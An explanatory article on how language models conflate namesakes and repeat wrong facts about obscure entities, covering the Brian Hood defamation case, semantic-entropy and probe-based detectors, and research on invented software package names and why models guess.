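# Entity conflation and stable wrong associations in language models

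## What these errors are and how repetition is measured

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, generate text one fragment at a time, following statistical patterns in the text they were trained on. They can produce fluent falsehoods about anything, but they have particular trouble with obscure entities, meaning people, places, organisations, works or products that appear only rarely in the training text. An entity conflation is an error in which a model presents facts about two or more entities as facts about one, typically because they share a name. A wrong association is an error in which a model links a real entity to a false attribute, such as a birthplace, an author or a criminal record. Many such errors change each time a user repeats the question, but others recur with the same meaning in answer after answer. A popular family of methods detects false answers by asking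 the same question repeatedly and looking for disagreement, so it can miss the errors that recur.

### The mayor and the bribery case

In late 2022, Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire near Melbourne, was the subject of a recurring error in which ChatGPT's answers described him as a culprit in bribery he had reported. He had worked in the early 2000s at Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, and had told the authorities that officers there and at a related firm, Securency, were paying bribes abroad to win contracts for printing banknotes. He was never charged, and Wilding (2024), of the University of Technology Sydney, notes that the Victorian Supreme Court commended his courage.

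Accounts from several people who saw such answers allow a rough comparison. According to Kelly (2023), in *Ground-breaking AI defamation case*, Hood's lawyers objected to statements that he had pleaded guilty to two counts of false accounting and received 30 months in prison. Hood told ABC News, in remarks reprinted by the Australian legal magazine LSJ, that the chatbot also gave him the 30-month sentence when he tried it himself. When a reporter asked the question for the BBC's *ChatGPT: Mayor starts legal bid over false bribery claim*, the answer said Hood had pleaded guilty to one count of bribery in 2012 and been sentenced to four years in prison. The guilt and the prison term recur, but the charge and the length of the sentence vary. This is a weak measurement of repetition because it relies on a handful of answers to questions that people worded in their own ways, including reporters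 trying to reproduce a known fault.

Much of the surrounding text was accurate. Hood told Kelly that some paragraphs had names, times and places "all spot on", and that no website contained the accusations. If he was right about the websites, the model had attached to his name an outcome that happened to other people in the real affair, rather than copying a false sentence.

Hood told The Courier, a newspaper in Victoria, that he eventually dropped the case because of the cost. By then OpenAI had corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error when users asked about him. An Ars Technica report archived by the AI Incident Database describes the block as a hard-coded filter that cut off ChatGPT's output at the name in any context. Such a filter matches only the text of the name, so it would also cut off answers about any other Brian Hood.

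### Two kinds of error, two ways of behaving

Wrong association is a safer label for the Hood error than conflation of Hood with a defendant. People did go to prison over Securency, but the press accounts identify no defendant whose plea and sentence match ChatGPT's versions, and those versions do not match each other.

Conflation is easier to trace, because each part of the answer is true of someone. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) collected 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, each shared by an average of 4.6 people. For each name, they gave five models the top five Wikipedia passages from a search and asked for a biography. One model, Llama-2-13b-chat, wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth date with the death date of a man from American football. A biography of John Hemming combined three men: a historian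 of the Incas, a pupil of Clapham Grammar School and an Oxford physics graduate.

Checking claims one at a time does not catch this mixing. FActScore, a standard measure, splits a text into small claims and calculates the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. It gave the Hemming paragraph 100%. Chiang and Lee's variant requires all the claims that a reader would take to be about one man to be true of the same man, and it gave the paragraph 71%. The models in these experiments were given the relevant passages, and answers from memory may go wrong differently.

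Both conflations and wrong associations can be stable or scattered. A stable error recurs with the same meaning in all or nearly all samples, while a scattered error changes from sample to sample. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give an example of scattered wrong associations in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They asked a model what the protein STARD10 does, which is to transfer lipids, and it variously answered that the protein regulates a growth pathway, the cell's internal skeleton, genetic recombination during cell division and the metabolism of fats. The false claim that Hood was convicted looks like a stable wrong association, though the evidence is only a few press reports.

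Conflations can also be stable or scattered. The error would be stable if a model gave the swimmer the other Hanley's death date every time, and scattered if it borrowed from a different namesake on each attempt. Chiang and Lee score one paragraph at a time, so their results don't show which is more common. A single answer can also contain both kinds of error, as in Hood's case, where the verdict stayed the same but the sentence varied.

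### Why an answer repeats or changes

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question $x$ and whatever text it has produced so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $s$ is therefore a product,

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x),$$

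where $s_i$ is the $i$-th token and $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it.

If the software always takes the likeliest token (greedy decoding), the same question gives essentially the same answer each time. Sampling instead picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so a continuation with probability 0.3 turns up about three times in ten. Temperature controls how random the choice is. In the usual scheme, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1, they have 0.84 and 0.16 at temperature 0.5, and at 0.1 the second token's probability is only about 0.0002. A low enough temperature makes answers repeat even when the original probabilities are close, so agreement between answers is informative only when the sampling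 gave them a fair chance to differ.

The probabilities a model assigns to possible next words depend on its training text. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) contrasts two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training text often mentioned the footballer will put most of the probability on "footballer" and very little on "carpenter". After "John Smith is a", the distribution may be flat, with many professions about equally likely, and sampling will then pick a wrong one more or less at random. An obscure entity leaves a weak trace in the sense that too few training sentences linked its name to anything in particular.

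John Smith is an odd example, though. The name is common, so the distribution could be flat because the training text describes many John Smiths or because the one in question is obscure, and the example does not separate these causes. More importantly, a flat distribution explains only errors that vary from one sample to the next. For a model to give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, its distribution must peak at that answer.

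### Turning agreement into a score

Manakul and colleagues built a detector on this contrast. Its premise is that a model's answers about something well covered in training will resemble one another, while invented details will diverge and contradict each other. They had GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, write a main passage at temperature 0 and then 20 more passages on the same subject at temperature 1. Each sentence of the main passage gets a score for how poorly the 20 samples support it. In the simplest version, a second prompt asks a language model whether a given sample supports the sentence, and the score is

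$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n,$$

where $x_i^n$ is 0 if sample $n$ supports sentence $i$, 1 if it does not, and 0.5 if the reply is unclear. A sentence that 15 of the 20 samples support scores 0.25. The test subjects came from the longest fifth of a set of Wikipedia articles, a choice that Manakul and colleagues made to keep very obscure subjects out, so the trial says little about the entities that cause the most trouble.

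*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced a more formal measure, semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues later refined. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, but it is misleading when applied directly to answers, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as two outcomes. Semantic entropy first merges answers that mean the same thing. In the paper's example, a model gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, which has an entropy of 0.94. Merging the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33.

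The method first draws a number of answers to the question; Farquhar and colleagues use ten, at temperature 1. It then sorts them into groups by mutual entailment: two answers go together if, given the question, each logically implies the other. A language model makes that judgement, comparing each new answer with one member of each existing group and starting a new group when nothing fits. Finally it computes the entropy over the groups,

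$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x),$$

where $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that an answer falls in group $c$. If the model's own probabilities are unavailable, the share of the samples in each group will serve. Farquhar and colleagues call this the discrete variant and report that it performs about as well.

Suppose a user asks ten times for the birthplace of a forgotten botanist who in fact came from Ghent.

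| Ten answers | Shares of the groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Bruges ten times | 1 | 0 |
| Bruges seven times, Ghent three times | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.61 |
| Ten different towns | 0.1 each | 2.30 |

The middle value is $-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3)$. The last is $\ln 10$, the highest score that ten answers can reach.

Ten answers of "Bruges" are all wrong, but they score 0, as would ten correct answers of "Ghent". The seven-to-three split includes the right town, yet it looks more doubtful than ten answers of "Bruges". Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They target what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and write that the method is not suited to consistent errors that a model has learned from its training data.

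Researchers compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

### What counts as the same answer

The grouping step also introduces errors. Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model by hand on 300 pairs of answers and found it right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Strict entailment tends to separate answers that a person would group together, as *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) argues with examples of rephrased answers. Farquhar and colleagues report a case in which "1998" and "1 October 1998" were put in separate groups, so a correct answer about the launch of a television service looked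 like a confabulation. An obscure person's birthplace could cause the same problem, since "Bruges" does not strictly imply "a village outside Bruges".

The result also depends on how the question is worded. If the 2023 version of ChatGPT is asked what happened to Brian Hood, "four years for bribery" and "30 months for false accounting" fall into different groups, and the disagreement would be flagged as a possible error. If it is asked whether a court convicted him, both answers become "yes". For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues therefore break a passage into single claims, have a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sample new answers to those questions. This procedure would probably flag the length of Hood's sentence but miss the false claim that he was convicted.

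The threshold for calling an error stable rather than scattered is also a choice. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) use a strict one in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They take the greedy answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5, and count a wrong answer as "self-consistent" only if all 16 mean the same thing.

Whether an error counts as stable under that definition depends heavily on the temperature. Suppose an answer depends on a choice between two tokens, and the wrong one has probability 0.9 at temperature 1. The chance that 15 independent samples are all wrong is $0.9^{15}$, or about 0.21. At temperature 0.5, the wrong token's probability rises to 0.988, and the chance of 15 wrong answers in a row rises to 0.83. The same error would usually be classed as scattered at temperature 1 and stable at temperature 0.5, so a count of stable errors means little without the temperature and the number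 of samples.

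## How often wrong answers repeat, and how detectors fare

Researchers have counted repeated mistakes in two settings, quiz questions and software package names. Models often repeated their mistakes in both, but neither setting involves obscure people.

### Stable errors in quiz questions

Tan and colleagues tested nine models on two public question sets, TriviaQA (trivia) and SciQ (science). The models were five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and four sizes of Llama, from 1 to 70 billion. Tan and colleagues discarded refusals such as "I don't know" and counted a wrong answer as stable only if it passed the strict test described earlier, with all 16 answers matching in meaning. The largest Llama model graded the answers, and its grades differed from a human check on 1 answer in 300.

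Scattered errors fell sharply as the models grew, but the number of stable errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly. Stable errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

The counts don't track individual questions from one model to the next, so they don't establish that increasing model size stops guessing but leaves stable errors uncorrected. A larger model may correct some of a smaller model's stable errors but consistently give one wrong answer to other questions, where the smaller model's answers varied. The total number of stable errors could then stay the same even if most of the individual errors changed.

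### What four kinds of detector catch

Tan and colleagues then built two test sets for each of four models. Both sets contained the same number of wrong answers, matched with equally many right ones, but one set's wrong answers were all stable and the other's all scattered. They tried four kinds of detector:

- Probability: the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer.
- Self-assessment: the model reads its own answer, and the score is the probability it gives to "True" when asked whether the answer is true or false.
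- Semantic entropy, computed from ten samples at temperature 0.5.
- A probe: a small neural network trained to predict errors from the model's hidden state, meaning the numbers inside the model that represent the text at a given layer and position. This probe uses the last token of the answer.

The AUROC scores for Llama-3.1-8B are typical. The last row adds a second model, which the next part explains.

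| Detector | SciQ, stable | SciQ, scattered | TriviaQA, stable | TriviaQA, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Self-assessment | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Same-set probe plus a second model | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

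Among detectors that need no training, semantic entropy is the best when errors are scattered and the worst when they are stable. Across all four models, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on scattered errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on stable ones.

Much of that collapse follows from how stable errors are defined. An error counts as stable only if its samples agree, which gives it a semantic entropy of 0. A right answer can then tie with a stable error or score higher, but never lower. AUROC counts a tie as half a success, so if 92% of right answers also score 0 and the rest score higher, the result is 0.46. The few AUROCs slightly above 0.5 mean that some stable errors did not score exactly 0, perhaps because the detector drew fresh samples and one of them differed.

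The other detectors give more independent evidence. Probes are the most interesting of these because they never look at repeated answers, yet they also score lower on stable errors. When Tan and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same question set, it scored 0.75 to 0.86 on stable errors across the four models, against 0.86 to 0.96 on scattered ones. They conclude that a model's own hidden states do not carry enough signal to detect stable errors. That is somewhat pessimistic, since scores well above 0.5 show that the hidden states carry some information about stable errors, though less than about scattered ones. A probe loses more of this information when it has to work on a different kind of question.

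### Adding a second model

To improve on this, Tan and colleagues feed the question and the answer to another model, the verifier, and train a second probe on the verifier's hidden states. The final score is a weighted average,

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\, s^{M} + \lambda\, s^{V},$$

where $s^M$ is the score from the model that wrote the answer, $s^V$ is the score from the verifier, and $\lambda$ is whatever weight worked best on held-out data. The method costs one pass through the verifier, whereas comparing sampled answers from two models takes 10 to 20 extra generations for each question.

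The second model helped on stable errors in every test, but the gain varied. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ questions, the model's own probe scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Qwen verifier raised the score to 0.836, a Llama verifier of the same size to 0.845, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama to 0.879. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen verifier, the best weight was $\lambda = 1$, so the answering model's own hidden states contributed nothing. The gain seems to come more from the larger model's greater knowledge than from the two models compensating for each other's errors.

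The case for using a second model rests on how little the two models' stable errors overlap. Llama-3.1-70B consistently gave the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made stable errors. This figure probably understates the overlap, because the same wrong answer in 14 of 15 Llama samples would not count. The overlap may also be low because Llama, which is five times larger, knows more of the answers. Still, a question can have many wrong answers, and models that erred independently would rarely settle on the same one. About a tenth of the stable errors therefore probably have a common cause, such as a falsehood in both models' training text.

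Tan and colleagues suggest that the causes might be widespread misconceptions in the training data or biases from the supervised stage of training, and they call for controlled experiments.

### Invented software packages

Programmers often install packages, which are bundles of code that other people publish on public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Programs written by language models sometimes call for packages that don't exist. An attacker who notices an invented name can register it and publish malicious code under it. *The Rise of Slopsquatting* (Gooding, 2025) describes this as a new kind of attack on software supply chains. The attack is worthwhile only if the model repeats the name.

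In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024; USENIX Security 2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often language models invent package names when writing code. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and collected 2.23 million package names. Of these, 440,445 (19.7%) were not in the registries, including 205,474 distinct invented names. OpenAI's models, the only commercial ones tested, invented 5.2% of the packages they named, while the open models invented 21.7%.

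They then drew 500 prompts that had already produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times, using Python and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B). Of the invented names, 43% came back in all ten runs and 39% never came back, which matches secondary accounts such as Gooding's. In total, 58% came back more than once, including the 43%. By subtraction, about 3% came back exactly once and 15% between two and nine times. In *Package Hallucinations* (2025), a magazine summary, the same team rounds these results to about 45% every time and about 60% at least once.

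The paper contains no count of names that fuse two real packages. Its nearest measure is edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn an invented name into the closest real one. The distance was 1 or 2 for 13.4% of the names, 3 to 5 for 37.9%, and 6 or more for 48.6%. Gooding takes the moderate similarity of the middle band to suggest shared naming structure or common usage patterns, but edit distance alone can't show that a model fused two names. For example, "rich-flask", a fusion of the real packages "rich" and "flask", would be five edits from "flask", while "numpy-flask" would be six edits away and fall into the highest band.

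The paper also found that 8.7% of the 76,489 package names that models invented for Python were real JavaScript packages. These errors are closer to wrong associations, because the model attached a real package to the wrong language. Only 0.17% of the names were packages that had once existed on PyPI and later disappeared.

Most of the distinct invented names (81%) were each produced by only one of the 16 models. This agrees with the low overlap that Tan and colleagues found, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a name that a model produces only once, by chance, will almost always be unique to that model. Spracklen and colleagues did not report what share of the persistent names were unique to one model.

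### What the two peaks mean

Of the invented names, 43% returned in all ten runs and 39% in none, with few in between. If every name had the same chance of returning, the counts would cluster around a single value. That chance would have to be about 0.92 for 43% of names to return every time, since $0.92^{10} \approx 0.43$, but then almost no names would be missing from all ten runs. The names must therefore differ widely in how likely they are to recur, so a single figure such as "names repeat 55% of the time" would describe hardly any of them.

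A temperature near zero can produce both peaks on its own, because a name that is slightly more likely than the alternatives then appears every time, and a slightly less likely one never appears. The two peaks therefore do not show that there are two different causes.

Temperature settings may have affected the package experiment. In the main part of the study, Spracklen and colleagues generated code at temperature 0.7 but asked for lists of packages at 0.01. At 0.01, asking the model which packages would help with the original problem would produce almost the same list each time. Another question asked which packages a freshly written program needed, and the program could change from run to run. The paper does not give the settings for the repeat test, but if they were the same, some of the peak at ten comes from the low temperature used for the lists.

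The choice of prompts also affects the results, because the test used only prompts that had already produced an invented name at least once, and some of those names had appeared by chance. A name with a 5% chance of appearing in any one run would be missing from all ten later runs 60% of the time.

Random sampling explains only part of the problem, however. When Spracklen and colleagues tried settings that stop a model from choosing unlikely tokens, the share of invented packages rose by 1.16% on average. In a later test of eight models, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), greedy decoding cut the share of invented Python packages only from 24.7% to 19.3%. Many invented names must therefore be the model's most likely answer, and sampling again at a lower temperature would only make them appear more consistently.

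### "Stable" depends on the test

The previous section showed that an error can be scattered at temperature 1 and stable at temperature 0.5. The table below extends that calculation to give the chance that every sample is the wrong answer, assuming that the wrong answer competes with a single alternative and that the choice between them is one token.

| Probability of the wrong answer at temperature 1 | 15 samples at temperature 1 | Its probability at temperature 0.5 | 15 samples at temperature 0.5 |
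|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5% | 0.84 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 21% | 0.988 | 83% |
| 0.95 | 46% | 0.997 | 96% |
| 0.99 | 86% | 0.9999 | 99.8% |

The test is hard to pass at temperature 1, where even an answer with probability 0.99 has a 14% chance of failing because at least one sample differs. It is much easier to pass at temperature 0.5, though how much easier depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability.

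Suppose a model asked for a forgotten botanist's birthplace gives one wrong town a probability of 0.3 and spreads the other 0.7 evenly over 70 towns. At temperature 1 it names the wrong town less than a third of the time, so the error would look scattered. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, which gives the wrong town $0.09 / (0.09 + 70 \times 0.0001) \approx 0.93$. The chance that all 15 samples name it is then about one third. A weak preference can therefore look like a stable error when there are many alternatives and each is unlikely. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues counted could be of this kind, but their data do not show how many. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) makes the related criticism that researchers have not measured how the share of errors that pass an agreement test changes with the threshold.

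Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoids the all-or-nothing threshold. His collision index is the chance that two wrong answers, drawn at random from a model's wrong answers to the same problem, are identical:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is the number that gave the particular wrong answer $a$. If six of eight wrong answers match and the other two are unique, $C = 30/56$, or about 0.54.

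Althoubi used the index to compare two sizes of the model Qwen3 with and without a written chain of reasoning before the answer. A switch turns the reasoning off without changing the model's parameters. Over five sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge problems, with eight answers to each problem at temperature 0.6, the index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13, meaning that the wrong answers were more alike. The difference persisted when he kept only problems on which both modes made at least two errors. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 0.37 to 0.14.

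The same probably doesn't hold for obscure entities. Reasoning can lead a model to the same wrong answer on a physics problem each time, but a model can't work out a botanist's birthplace by reasoning.

A wrong answer can also be called stable if it persists when the question changes. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) separates persistent falsehoods from random ones by checking whether they recur across different prompts. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "semantic illusion" for a wrong answer to a question that the model can answer correctly in another wording, or in the same wording on another attempt. It reserves "confabulation" for errors that persist through every change except further training. Farquhar and colleagues use that word for arbitrary errors, so it can mislead readers comparing papers.

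The wording test and the repetition test can give conflicting results. A model that names Bruges 15 times out of 15 might name Ghent, the right answer, when the question mentions the botanist's profession. Its error is a semantic illusion even though it is stable under sampling. If a model instead names a different wrong town every time, and never the right one however the user words the question, its error is scattered but still counts as a confabulation in the 2026 paper's sense.

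Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, define stability differently. They add small random numbers to a model's numerical representation of the question and call a wrong answer stubborn if the probabilities of the possible answers barely change. Correct, well-established answers also pass this test. To tell the two apart, they propose that a model learns well-supported facts from many contexts, so small changes to its parameters hardly affect them, whereas stubborn errors rest on a few noisy examples and are easily disrupted by such changes. They describe the facts as lying in flat regions and the errors in sharp ones. They measured the errors' regions as about 2.5 times sharper, and report that a detector built on this difference beat methods based on entropy and on hidden states.

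Under their hypothesis, the detector could flag true answers about obscure entities along with repeated errors. A true birthplace that appeared in two training documents would also rest on a few examples, so the detector could flag it if sharpness measures how much support an answer had in training.

### How far the results carry over to obscure people

Trivia questions mostly concern things that many people have written about, and science questions mostly ask for concepts. Neither set tests what happens when several people share a name. Package names are obscure enough, but the model has to produce the name, whereas a user who asks about a person supplies the name and wants facts. Many packages might also serve a given purpose, while a person has only one birthplace. The invented package usually matches no real entity, so there is no namesake for the model to confuse it with. Tan and colleagues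 also removed refusals, which could matter a good deal for questions about people about whom a model has little information.

The closest measurement on rare entities comes from *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), which compares errors on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known facts, with errors on TriviaQA, which covers common facts. For errors where the model gave its wrong answer a probability of at least 0.95, the paper reports where the correct answer ranked among the possible next tokens. On TriviaQA, the correct answer had a median rank of 5 or 6 and was in the top two in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. On PopQA, its median rank was 42 in Mistral-7B and 16 in Qwen-8B, and it was outside the top 100 in 34.7% and 19.0% of cases, respectively.

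This experiment did not sample repeated answers, but the table above allows an estimate. If the probability of 0.95 applies to the whole answer at temperature 1, an error of this kind would pass the 15-sample test at temperature 0.5 at least 96% of the time. Raising the temperature would make the answers vary, but for a rare fact the new answers would mostly be wrong too, because the correct answer ranks so low. Because the study starts from confident errors, it doesn't show how common they are among all of a model's answers about rare entities.

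*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) identifies answers that a model repeats in more than 80% of samples but that score low on consistency across neighbouring questions. A language model rated how well known each subject was on a scale from 1 to 10. The median rating was about 4 for subjects with low neighbour consistency and about 7 for those with high consistency. The paper interprets the low-consistency answers as rote memorisation of obscure facts. If that is right, ten matching answers about an obscure person are weaker evidence of knowledge than ten about a famous one.

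None of these experiments measures how often a model repeats the same false statement about an obscure person. To test this directly, researchers could ask models about little-known people, including some who share a name, sample many answers at temperature 1, and report the full distribution of repeat counts.

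## The view that the model is guessing

The simplest explanation for a false statement about an obscure entity is that the model learned nothing about the matter and produced something plausible anyway. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the most exact version of this view in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text, leads to errors even if the text contains none, and that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

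### Facts that follow no pattern

A model can learn to spell because spelling has regularities that appear in thousands of texts, but birthdays have no such regularities. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already separated facts like birthdays from facts that a system could work out, and the later paper calls the first kind arbitrary facts. In its definition, each question has a fixed set of possible answers, and the correct one is picked at random, with equal odds for each answer and independently of every other question. Memorising a thousand birthdays therefore does not help a model predict another one.

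Kalai and colleagues estimate how many errors follow using the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question comes up only once. Suppose a tiny training text contains ten statements of birthdays, with five about Einstein, three about a famous singer and one each about two little-known botanists. The singleton rate is 2 out of 10, or 20%. It is not 50%, even though two of the four people appear only once, because the rate is a share of statements, not of people.

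Facts that the model saw only once help predict its errors because they indicate how often it will be asked about facts it never saw. Alan Turing devised the estimate, in which the share of observations that have occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. In the example, if users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 20% of questions will concern someone who never appeared in it. The model can fail on those questions even if it has memorised both botanists.

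Kalai and colleagues' proof uses the model to classify statements as true or false. Half the statements are true and half are random false ones, and a statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it more than a certain small probability. They show that the model's error rate when it writes answers is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier. For someone whose birthday never appeared in the training data, the classifier can't tell the right date from a wrong one, so it errs half the time. Doubling that rate means that nearly every date the model gives for such people is wrong.

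The exact result is that, with at least 99% probability,

$$E \ge S - \delta - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Here $E$ is the model's error rate, $S$ is the singleton rate, $W$ is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 if all the questions ask for birthdays) and $N$ is the number of training examples. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model produces the answers it rates above the threshold and how often those answers occur in the distribution it is imitating.

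Kalai and colleagues illustrate the bound with a singleton rate of 20%, for which they expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays. The bound approaches that figure only when the training set is very large. With $\delta = 0$, it is only 7.7% for a million birthday statements and 18.0% for a hundred million. They also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about the singleton rate, so the estimate is close to the best achievable in this idealised setting.

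The guarantee applies to base models, which have only been pretrained. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate the training text poorly and $\delta$ would be large. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the idea that false answers are inevitable.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of records that appeared only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The strength of the relationship varied with the model and the data, so they treat the bound as a guide.

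However, the false records in that experiment look more like conflations than blind guesses. A bigram model puts a title after a co-star only if that pair appeared in its training data, so its errors join fragments of true records. For example, it can list two actors from one film and then give the title of a different film in which the second actor appeared. The experiment therefore supports the link between rare facts and errors more than the idea that the errors are guesses.

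### Why guessed birthdays scatter

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their proof describes a model that would behave this way. It memorises every answer in its training data, and when it answers any other question, it spreads its probability evenly over all the possibilities. Each date then has a probability of 1/365. Ten samples would all differ 88% of the time, which is also the chance that ten people all have different birthdays. Semantic entropy would be at or near its maximum. The chance that all ten would agree is about $10^{-23}$.

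Lowering the temperature would not change this, because it leaves equal probabilities equal. A perfectly even guess scatters at any temperature above zero.

Calibration keeps these guesses spread out. Among the answers that a fully calibrated model gives with probability 0.95, about 95% are right, so stable errors can make up only a small part of its confident answers. A model that answered "1 January" for everyone whose birthday it never saw would be wrong 364 times in 365, about as often as the model that spreads its guesses, but $\delta$ would rise to roughly the singleton rate and the lower bound would fall to about zero. The bound concerns how many errors a calibrated model makes. Whether a particular error repeats depends on how far the model departs from calibration, and Kalai and colleagues note that post-training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour, may cause such departures.

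Three dates are too few to show that DeepSeek-V3 was choosing evenly among possible dates, and other examples suggest that guesses usually have some structure. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the paper, a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The paper compares the titles given by three models. All three were wrong, but they sounded like work on machine learning or algorithms, which is his field, and ChatGPT's answer also named the right university. These models had learned something about him and guessed only what they hadn't learned.

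### Why models answer instead of declining

Even if a model spreads probability evenly over dates, post-training could teach it to say that it doesn't know instead of giving one. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, which is higher than the zero for "I don't know". Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its instructions could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details.

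Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A threshold of 0.75 deducts three points for an error, so answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. The birthday guess would have an expected score of about −2.99.

The *Nature* version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors, but o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy. This shows that the accuracy score favours the model that guesses, but not that such scores made o4-mini guess. Showing that would require training the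 same model under different scoring rules.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B, now an old and small model, with reinforcement learning, which pushes a model towards responses that earn higher rewards. They compared two reward schemes. Both gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, but the first gave −3 for abstaining and the second gave 0. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess earns −1.75 on average, which is better than abstaining under the first scheme and worse under the second. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained under the first scheme increasingly guessed at random, and the model trained under the second increasingly abstained. This is good evidence that rewards can determine whether a model guesses, though abstaining at the right moment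 also requires some internal signal that the question is unfamiliar.

### How a guess can repeat

Scoring by accuracy favours guessing, and it also favours giving the same guess every time. In the botanist example, suppose a model gives Bruges a probability of 0.3 and each of 70 other towns 0.01. If those probabilities are accurate, a model that samples from them will be right 9.7% of the time, while one that always answers "Bruges" will be right 30% of the time. Training for accuracy would therefore tend to turn a weak preference into a fixed answer. This conclusion comes from arithmetic, and an experiment would have to show how strong the effect is in practice.

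A model can also repeat itself because it has learned a default. Kang and colleagues studied fine-tuning, in which developers continue training a model on a smaller set of examples. Some of those examples ask about things that the model never learned in pretraining. They propose that the model can still reduce its training error on these by learning what the answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. The result is a single distribution for all of them:

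$$G = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in U} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

where $U$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $s_i$ is the training signal for example $i$ (such as the target answer), $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $P$ ranges over the possible distributions of answers. The winning distribution, $G$, does not depend on the question, so Kang and colleagues call it a "blind guess".

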